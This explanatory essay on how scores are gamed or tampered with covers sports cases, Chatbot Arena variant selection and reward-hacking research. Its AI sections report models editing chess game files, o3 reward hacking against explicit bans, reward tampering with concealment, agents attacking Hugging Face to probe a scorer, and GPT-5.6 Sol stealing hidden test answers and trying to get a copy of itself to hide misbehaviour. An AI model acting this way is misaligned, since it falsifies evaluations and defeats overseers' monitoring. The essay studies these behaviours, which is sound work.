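In skeleton, athletes slide headfirst down an ice track on a small sled. The sport's governing body, the International Bobsleigh and Skeleton Federation (IBSF), uses ranking points to decide how many Olympic places each country gets. In the lower-level North American Cup, the points for each finishing position depend on how many names officials draw before the race.

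| Names drawn | Share of full points |
|---|---|
| 21 or more | 100% |
| 16 to 20 | 75% |
| 11 to 15 | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 25% |

Canada entered six women in the last women's race of the 2026 qualifying season, held at Lake Placid, New York, on 11 January. IBSF Appeals Tribunal's *Final Order* (2026) reports that Canada then told four of them not to take part in official training, which athletes must complete to enter the draw. That cut the field from 23 to 19, according to CKPG Today's *Canadian sliders support coach’s decision that drew ire of other athletes, countries*, so the race carried 75 per cent of full points.

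Katie Uhlaender, an American who had competed at five Winter Olympics, won the race and received 90 points instead of 120. The United States had two Olympic places, which went to her teammates Kelly Curtis, with 798 points, and Mystique Ro, with 762. Uhlaender finished the season with 744 points. With full points for the race she would have had 774, enough to pass Ro but not Curtis.

Canada's coach, Joe Cecchini, had been worried that Canada might lose an Olympic place if other countries' athletes did well. Michigan Public's *U.S. sledder Katie Uhlaender appeal denied, won't race at Milan Cortina Olympics* (2026) quotes a phone call Uhlaender recorded, in which Cecchini told her, "I can just eliminate any possibilities here." Canada's federation said it had acted for the welfare of its young athletes, and that the decision was "appropriate, transparent" and in line with "the integrity of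 the sport".

Swaney used small fields to raise her own ranking, while Canada made a field smaller to hold down other athletes' rankings, which serves the same purpose when places depend on rank. Canada did not need to do this, because the tribunal found that full points would not have changed the number of places for any country. The athlete who may have lost an Olympic place was an American competing with another American for it.

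The steps in the points scale made this easy. When the field drops from 21 names to 20, every finisher loses a quarter of her points, and Canada had enough entrants to cause that drop by itself. If points rose in proportion to the number of names up to 21, the winner in a field of 19 would receive about 109 points, and Canada's four withdrawals would have reduced Uhlaender's points by 11 instead of 30.

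### Three rulings and no decision

Uhlaender first complained to the IBSF's Interim Integrity Unit, which rejected her petition but recommended that the IBSF remind participants of their sporting obligations. DW's *Uhlaender low on Olympic options after CAS appeal fails* (2026) adds that the IBSF's reason for the rejection was that nobody had broken a rule.

The appeals tribunal considered the case afresh and took Uhlaender's version of the facts as true. It was satisfied that the Canadians' action was "intentional and directed to reducing the points available", and found that substantial evidence supported her over Canada's welfare explanation. Because the tribunal assumed the facts without hearing both sides dispute them, its findings carry less weight than a verdict after a trial, though the recording also supports them. The tribunal still dismissed her complaint on 23 January. It could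 punish an offender, but it had no power to grant what she mainly wanted, which was full points for a race in which officials had drawn only 19 names.

The tribunal also left open whether Canada had done anything wrong. Skeleton's rules let a team withdraw an entry at any time, and the IBSF's code of ethics exempts conduct that the competition rules expressly permit. But the IBSF has also adopted the Olympic code against manipulating competitions, which can apply even if no technical rule has been broken. The tribunal also questioned whether skipping training without explanation is the same as withdrawing. So the case is gaming under the code of ethics and perhaps cheating under the Olympic code. It isn't tampering, because there really were only 19 names in the draw.

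Uhlaender then went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which sets up a temporary panel for each Olympics. On 2 February, the panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction because it could hear only disputes that had arisen on or after 27 January, and this one had arisen by 23 January at the latest (CAS, 2026). The panel therefore didn't consider whether Canada had manipulated the race. Canada and the IBSF had also argued that extra points would not have sent Uhlaender to the Games automatically, because the American authorities choose their own team. When the panel ruled, no international body had imposed a sanction on Canada.

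Points can depend on the strength of a field instead of its size. In the FIDE Circuit, a season-long chess competition that offers another route to the Candidates, FIDE multiplies the points from a tournament by a factor k. To calculate k, it takes the average rating of the eight highest-rated players, subtracts 2500 and divides by 100. An outright winner's 11 points become 27.5 if the average is 2750, but only 5.5 if it is 2550. Sending home four of the weakest entrants from a field of 23 would not change k. A team could still lower k by withdrawing one of its best players, but it would give up more than by leaving out four juniors.

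### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*. As in Elo, a rating difference corresponds to a probability of winning, but Bradley–Terry fits all the ratings to the whole record of votes at once instead of adjusting them after each game. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of votes.

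The site also lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. A company can therefore test many variants and release the highest-scoring one, while the other scores stay private. This makes the released model look better than it is, even if the variants are equally good.

Take 27 equally good variants, and let the votes measure each one with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is roughly the precision of 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. The share of votes that a model wins then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1200, or about 1.4 percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about seven rating points. The chance that a particular variant scores more than 20 points too high is only 2.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

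1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46 per cent.

On average, the best score among the 27 is 20 points above the true rating. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, with a company doing the selecting. Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
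| 50 | 22.5 |

Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly honest product development. If their true ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the winner will score about 28 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to better quality and half to luck.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The number 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to see which anonymous models were taking part. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.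 Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's variants, so they tested the effect with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

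LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true. The intervals were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this noise.

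LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If each variant received 3,000 votes, the arithmetic above would give about 14 points, which is much closer to LMArena's estimate than to either figure from the simulation.

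LMArena added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after the release. By then, the company has already had its launch-day publicity. How quickly the bias disappears depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. If a model starts with 1,200 votes and a score that is 20 points too high, and the site pools these votes with 2,000 new ones, the score will still be 7.5 points too high on average. If the site counts only the new votes, the bias disappears at once.

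The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Even a public policy could mainly benefit companies with many variants to test.

### Training on the votes

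Private testing also gives a company data, because the site sends users' prompts to the models and a provider with many models receives many prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them.

To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. The version trained without any won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts in the style of the site, and the version trained on a mixture containing 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. The extra data did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI judge, not people, compares the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show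 that the model would have risen by a similar amount on the real leaderboard, although Singh and colleagues report that the two rankings correlate closely.

Whether training on the data counts as gaming depends on what the leaderboard is meant to measure. According to The Decoder, LMArena's team wrote that if testing and data help models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is correct if the leaderboard is meant to measure people's votes. But companies and journalists cite it as a measure of which model is most capable, and votes are only a proxy for capability.

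Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised for human preference, not the one that Meta released for download. Its label on the site included the word "Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the site's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" and promised to add the downloadable version. New votes on the first version would not have corrected the ranking, because the score belonged to a model that people could not download.

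If there was gaming in any of these cases, developers did it. They decide how many variants to submit and which score to publish, while the model only answers prompts. The best-of-27 effect isn't evidence of reward hacking, because it would be just as large if all 27 variants were copies of one honest model. Training on votes is closer to reward hacking because it changes the model's policy, which can learn to win votes without improving the answers, much as a policy can overoptimise a reward model.

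### What the operators changed

After the dispute, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By September 2025, the rule covered any model tested before release. LMArena (2025) marks such a model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't say how many that is. It also keeps a public list of models it has retired.

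Arena (2026), the version from 30 April, adds a rule for cases like Maverick. A company may now get a score on the leaderboard up to two weeks before a model is generally available, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The sampling rule has also changed since September, when higher-rated models appeared in more battles. Public models now typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments for new and leading ones.

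Companies may still test several variants and see the results privately, and they may withdraw an unreleased model before its score has settled. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to set a limit for each provider, such as three variants at a time. With the 10-point standard deviation used above, a limit of three in total would cut the average excess from 20 points to 8.5. A limit of three at a time would achieve less, because a company could test nine batches of three and still pick the best of 27.

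## Interfering with the scorer

In most of the cases so far, the score accurately recorded what had happened. Nakamura won the games that FIDE rated, and people cast the votes that Arena counted. Tampering with the scorer makes the record itself false.

To produce a score, a person or a sensor registers what happens in the contest, a rule converts it into points, and someone records the total. A contestant who games the score changes only what happens in the contest, while one who tampers with it interferes with one of these steps, for example by sending the sensor a false signal or altering the recorded total.

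A gamed score usually still contains some information. The cautious batter's average makes him look better than he is, but he had to make the runs. If a player can write any number on the scorecard, his score need not depend on how well he bats.

Tampering also needs access that most gaming doesn't. A batter needs only his bat to play slowly, but he has to get hold of the scorecard to change it. Organisers can therefore prevent much tampering by keeping contestants away from the scorer. This is harder in fencing, where each contestant's weapon is part of the scoring equipment.

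### Boris Onishchenko's épée

Modern pentathlon combined riding, fencing, shooting, swimming and running at the 1976 Olympics in Montreal. Boris Onishchenko of the Soviet Union had won the individual silver medal four years earlier and was one of the best fencers in the sport. Each fencing bout ended with the first hit, and if neither fencer scored within three minutes, both lost.

Pentathletes fence with an épée, a sword with two wires running along its length. Pressing the tip against an opponent connects the wires and closes an electrical circuit. The circuit runs through the fencer's jacket to a scoring box, which turns on a light (Sports Illustrated, *The Curious Case of the Electrified Épée*, 2020). The box detects a closed circuit, which is a proxy for a hit.

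When Onishchenko fenced Adrian Parker of Great Britain, the light came on and Parker protested that the sword hadn't touched him. The referee briefly inspected the weapon and let the hit stand. Onishchenko's next British opponent was Jim Fox, and the light came on while the tip of Onishchenko's sword pointed at the ceiling. The referee cancelled the hit and confiscated the weapon.

Officials at first announced only that the sword was faulty, and deducted a few points. The British team protested that the fault was deliberate, and Charles Debeur, the head of the International Fencing Federation, took the weapon apart. Someone had drilled a hole in the grip and covered it with chamois leather. Onishchenko could close the circuit by pressing a metal button inside with two fingers. The appeals jury called this indisputable fraud and disqualified him. His teammates could continue only as individuals,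 and Britain won the team gold medal.

Onishchenko denied that the weapon was his, according to *Russian out for cheating*, an NZPA news agency report from that week. His denial is hard to believe, because the weapon had a left-handed grip and he was the only left-hander in the Soviet team.

The scoring box worked perfectly. People caught Onishchenko because they could see the light come on when his sword hadn't touched his opponent. If he had pressed the button only when his tip was close, he might have got away with it. Two members of the British team take his bad timing as a sign that he was using the weapon for the first time. His teammate Boris Mosolov suspects that Onishchenko had already used it in London that April, and says that at the Soviet championships the light came on whether Onishchenko touched his opponent or not. Mosolov lost a likely gold medal because of the affair and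 has not forgiven him, so his account needs some caution.

Nobody has settled whether Onishchenko cheated in earlier competitions, so his earlier victories remain in doubt. Fox, who had fenced him for years, thought he was the best fencer in the world and had no need to cheat. That may be true, but the results can't confirm it, because a false hit would have been recorded the same way as an honest one.

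### The Norwegian ski suits

A larger suit helps a ski jumper fly further, so the International Ski and Snowboard Federation (FIS) approves suits before a competition and puts microchips in them. On 7 March 2025, the day before the men's large hill event at the world championships in Trondheim, somebody secretly filmed a hotel room there through a gap in the black fabric covering the windows. DW (2025) reports that the film showed somebody working on jumping suits with a sewing machine while the Norwegian head coach, Magnus Brevig, was in the room.

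Marius Lindvik of Norway finished second the next day and his teammate Johann André Forfang finished fourth, according to the Associated Press (2026), though DW reports that Forfang finished fifth. FIS disqualified both. Officials could confirm the alteration only by tearing open the seams. The Norwegian team at first denied wrongdoing but later admitted it.

Investigators concluded that Brevig, his assistant Thomas Lobben and the suit technician Adrian Livelten had conspired to put non-elastic thread into the crotch of both suits. In January 2026, the FIS Ethics Committee (2026) banned each of them for 18 months and ordered each to pay 5,000 Swiss francs towards costs. The bans ran until September 2026 because the time already served under suspension since March 2025 counted towards them.

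The two jumpers had each already accepted a three-month ban and agreed to pay 2,000 francs. In FIS's *Settlement Agreement Pursuant to Rule 61 of the FEC Procedural Rules* (2025), they agreed that they should have checked their suits and asked about the night-time adjustments. FIS did not charge them with knowing what the staff had done. Lindvik kept the normal hill title he had won earlier in the championships, and both men kept their bronze medals from the team event. Brevig and Livelten insisted that they had cheated only before the large hill event.

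Unlike Onishchenko's hits, the jumps were real. The committee compared the case with doping, where the recorded result is also accurate. The tampering affected a different measurement, the equipment check. The microchip still identified each suit as FIS-approved, but FIS had not approved the alterations.

The three staff members argued that nobody had shown that the thread improved performance. The committee gave this argument no weight because the staff admitted that improving performance was the purpose. Intent is a reasonable basis for judging their conduct, but it doesn't establish how much the alteration changed the result.

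They also argued that others had escaped punishment for similar conduct. Several former jumpers had publicly admitted breaking the equipment rules, and a former FIS official told investigators that several countries had manipulated equipment in the 2023–24 season. The committee was willing to assume that an unknown number of jumpers had gone unpunished, but it did not accept that FIS had approved of this. It also distinguished the Norwegian staff, who had changed how the suits were made, from athletes who shake or stretch a suit a little to get it past the inspectors, though both break the rules.

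The staff added that no ski-jumping support staff had been banned for this before. The committee thought this came "perilously close" to saying they had taken the risk because the penalty would be small.

Some simple arithmetic shows why small penalties fail when tampering is hard to detect. Suppose an altered suit brings a gain g if officials miss it and a loss L if they find it, and they find it with probability d. Altering the suit pays on average if

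(1 − d) × g > d × L.

If officials catch one altered suit in twenty, the loss from being caught has to be more than 19 times the gain from escaping detection, or tampering is still worthwhile on average. If the loss is only as large as the gain, tampering is worthwhile unless officials catch at least half of the altered suits. The committee noted that athletes who intentionally take banned drugs face a standard ban of four years. It said it might have chosen a longer ban than FIS had requested, and a future panel might impose one.

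### What a program can reach

Whether a trained system can tamper with its scorer depends on what its designers let it control. AlphaGo could only choose its next move, so it had no way to change how the score was counted. A language model working as an *agent* can run commands and edit files on a computer. If the files that hold a game's position or a test's results are on that computer and nothing protects them, the agent can edit them with the same tools it uses for its work.

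Wang and colleagues classify manipulating an AI judge separately from tampering with tests or logs. An AI judge has to read the answer it scores, so a model can influence it without access to files. If a model's answer included instructions to the judge and the judge followed them, that would be closer to tampering than to gaming, because the text would change how the scorer worked.

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, tested what language models do when told to win at chess against a strong engine. Some altered the game instead of trying to win by ordinary moves. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) summarises such experiments as showing that some reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) change the test environment when ordinary play seems unlikely to work. As with Onishchenko's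 épée, the score then shows a win that never took place.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes a separate test with four scenarios. One was an adapted version of the chess task, and another came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks developed by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The other two concerned attempts to shut a model down. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 and o1-preview and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

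Across the scenarios, o3 showed by far the most behaviour resembling reward hacking, often even when the instructions forbade it, and o1-preview showed the second most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4. The researchers considered this consistent with Palisade's results and with METR's June 2025 findings on frontier models.

The chess task has an obvious weakness as a measure of how often models tamper, because a model playing fairly against a much stronger engine has almost no chance of winning. The test therefore shows what a model does when fair play is almost certain to fail. Barbados was in a similar position when it scored its own goal, and few football matches are like that. A model that wins most of its games fairly might never tamper with the files.

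An instruction to win is also ambiguous. A person given a computer, a chess program and an order to win might reasonably wonder whether the task is a computing puzzle. An explicit ban removes that doubt, so o3's behaviour under such a ban is more worrying than its behaviour without one. Whether any of these models intended to deceive anyone is a separate question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results of the follow-up test using a single prompt, and a version of the same model was among the five under test. A judge might be lenient towards its own model or others from the same company. The agreement with Palisade and METR makes leniency less likely to explain the whole ranking, but it doesn't make the exact rates reliable.

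Tampering can be rare even when researchers deliberately create opportunities for it. Ozer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Denison and colleagues gave models a sequence of tasks with growing opportunities to tamper. The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide it in seven of those. We can't compare these results with o3's to judge which model is more honest, because the tasks, instructions and definitions all differed.

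Agents may also try to learn about a scorer before they can influence it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

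### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do honestly. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

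METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

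These two examples are more like stealing an exam paper than changing the marks. A model that finds the expected answer can submit it to a working scorer, which will correctly report a match. METR's definition of cheating therefore covers more than tampering, but either kind of cheating can produce a pass that gives little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

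| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates would make it look far stronger than Opus 4.6.

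An invented example shows how the same attempts can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length and cheats more often on longer tasks.

| Task length | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating is failure | Success rate if discarded | Success rate if cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
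| 2 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is between 2 and 8 hours, or about 4 hours if the rate falls steadily with each fourfold increase in length. If the cheating attempts are left out, it is about 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate stays above 50 per cent even for the longest task, so any estimate has to extrapolate beyond it. METR likewise considers 270 hours well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

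Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of the same length. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, the remaining attempts make it look better than it is. Leaving attempts out also reduces the data, and in the example only three attempts remain at 32 hours. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

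METR's usual rule underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and overestimates it if some cheating escaped detection. It is still the most sensible rule for deciding whether to give the model real work, because an employer who wants a working program gains little from one that only passes the tests. It is less suitable for estimating the most the model could do without shortcuts.

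METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. It also warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate depends partly on how the test is written.

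OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says they had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

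METR found it reassuring in one way that the model cheated openly. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

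The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy. A developer can lower it by training a model to cheat less, but the same training may teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitors miss. METR argues that a conventional test before release can't tell the two outcomes apart, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

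## How optimisation separates a proxy from its target

When a policy is trained on a flawed proxy, the proxy and the target usually improve together at first, but later the proxy keeps improving while the target gets worse. Since 2022, researchers have worked out when this can happen, measured how far training can go before it does, and proposed ways to stop training in time.

### When a reward is hackable

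Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies the same return when one is really better, but it never gives the worse one a higher return.

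A proxy is unhackable if raising its score never makes the true outcome worse. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot simply chooses a set of rooms to clean. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable. By cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, the robot raises its reward from 0 to 1 while the number of clean rooms falls from two to one. Roughly, the owner can leave rooms out of the reward if their combined value is no greater than that of any single room she includes.

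That rule fails once the robot can choose at random. Take three policies and a simplified proxy that ignores the difference between the two worse ones:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

No switch between A, B and C raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But a robot could follow A one day in ten and C on the other nine. Switching from B to this mixed policy raises the average proxy from 0 to 0.1 and cuts the average true reward from 6 to 1.

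If the designer gives B a proxy value of 0.5, a policy that follows A 55 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a higher proxy than B (0.55) but a lower true reward (5.5 against 6). If the designer gives B a value of 0.7, a policy that follows A 65 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a lower proxy than B (0.65) but a higher true reward (6.5). Only 0.6 works, and the proxy is then the true reward divided by ten, which is no simpler than the true reward itself.

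Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives them all the same return and so provides no training signal. The same is true over only the policies that come close to maximising the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state. If the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without meeting either condition, but some true rewards still have no useful simplification.

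The theorem shows only that hacking is possible. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only way to exploit it is some elaborate behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They admit that their definition is arguably too strict.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a looser definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They point out that training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would give terrible results, but nobody would call this reward hacking. They therefore consider only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward in the situations encountered by a *reference policy*, such as the model before training. They define hacking as the case where the policy with the highest proxy return earns less true reward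 than the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy has a true reward of 5, and training raises the true reward to 9 before lowering it to 8. The drop from 9 to 8 makes the proxy reward hackable under Skalse's definition, but under the newer definition no hacking has occurred, because 8 is still better than 5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition to prove that a repaired reward is no longer hackable.

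### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when agents train on flawed proxies. They built nine of these for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and Riverraid, an Atari game about a fighter plane. They sorted the flaws into three kinds, which also occur in sport:

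| Kind | Mistake | Example from the traffic simulation | Example from sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Two points for a win, if the organisers want teams to attack |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea | Average speed instead of average journey time | Finishing position instead of skill |
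| Scope | The proxy covers only part of what matters | Speed only near a junction | Comparing runners-up without their results against the last-placed team |

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

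In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic a little, while agents with larger networks stopped theirs on the slip road and never merged them.

A hypothetical example shows how stopping a merging car can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres a second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 24, and the average speed of all 21 rises to 22.9. Over a 2.4-kilometre journey, the motorway drivers save 20 seconds each. But if the stopped car takes an hour to complete the journey, the average journey time rises from 120 seconds to 267.

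The three traffic cases are the best evidence, because the other two failures are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see the danger. Someone who cared less about that damage would call the policy an improvement. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only for a patient who would choose the cheaper treatment.

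The true reward also fell when agents became more capable in ways other than size. Longer training, more precise control of actions and better information each lowered it in one simulation. A high correlation between proxy and true reward didn't prevent hacking. The correlation was positive in all but one of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, and agents still hacked several of those proxies.

A sudden fall in the true reward is hard to predict from smaller agents, because the proxy and the true reward may improve together until then. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

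### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the result with the gold model.

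The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves a policy using the *KL divergence*, in nats. For each answer, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the new policy gives.

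For best-of-n, one can calculate it exactly. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction u of all the answers the model might write. To be picked it has to beat n − 1 others, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of this divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, closely follows

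R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Near the start, the score rises at a rate of α. As d grows, the term βd² catches up. The slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where the score is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone at d = 10.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold score if α = 1 and β = 0.1 |
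|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Nobody can sample 200 billion answers to a question, so best-of-n would be quite safe with this proxy. Gao and colleagues tested less reliable proxies than the one in the table, with n up to 60,000, and gold scores rose and then fell within that range. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

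For reinforcement learning, the best fit was slightly different:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence to reach the same score, so a given number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

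Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, because regressional error alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never make it fall. They attribute β mostly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

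Developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, and this penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting policy. In these experiments, it worked no better than stopping early. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result might differ under other training settings.

Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a model with 1.2 billion, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with the traffic simulation, where larger networks did more harm. The difference may be because the language models started from a policy that already gave reasonable answers, while the traffic agents had to discover their whole strategy in training. With only two sizes of language model, the experiment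 can't rule out a sudden change at a larger size. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula.

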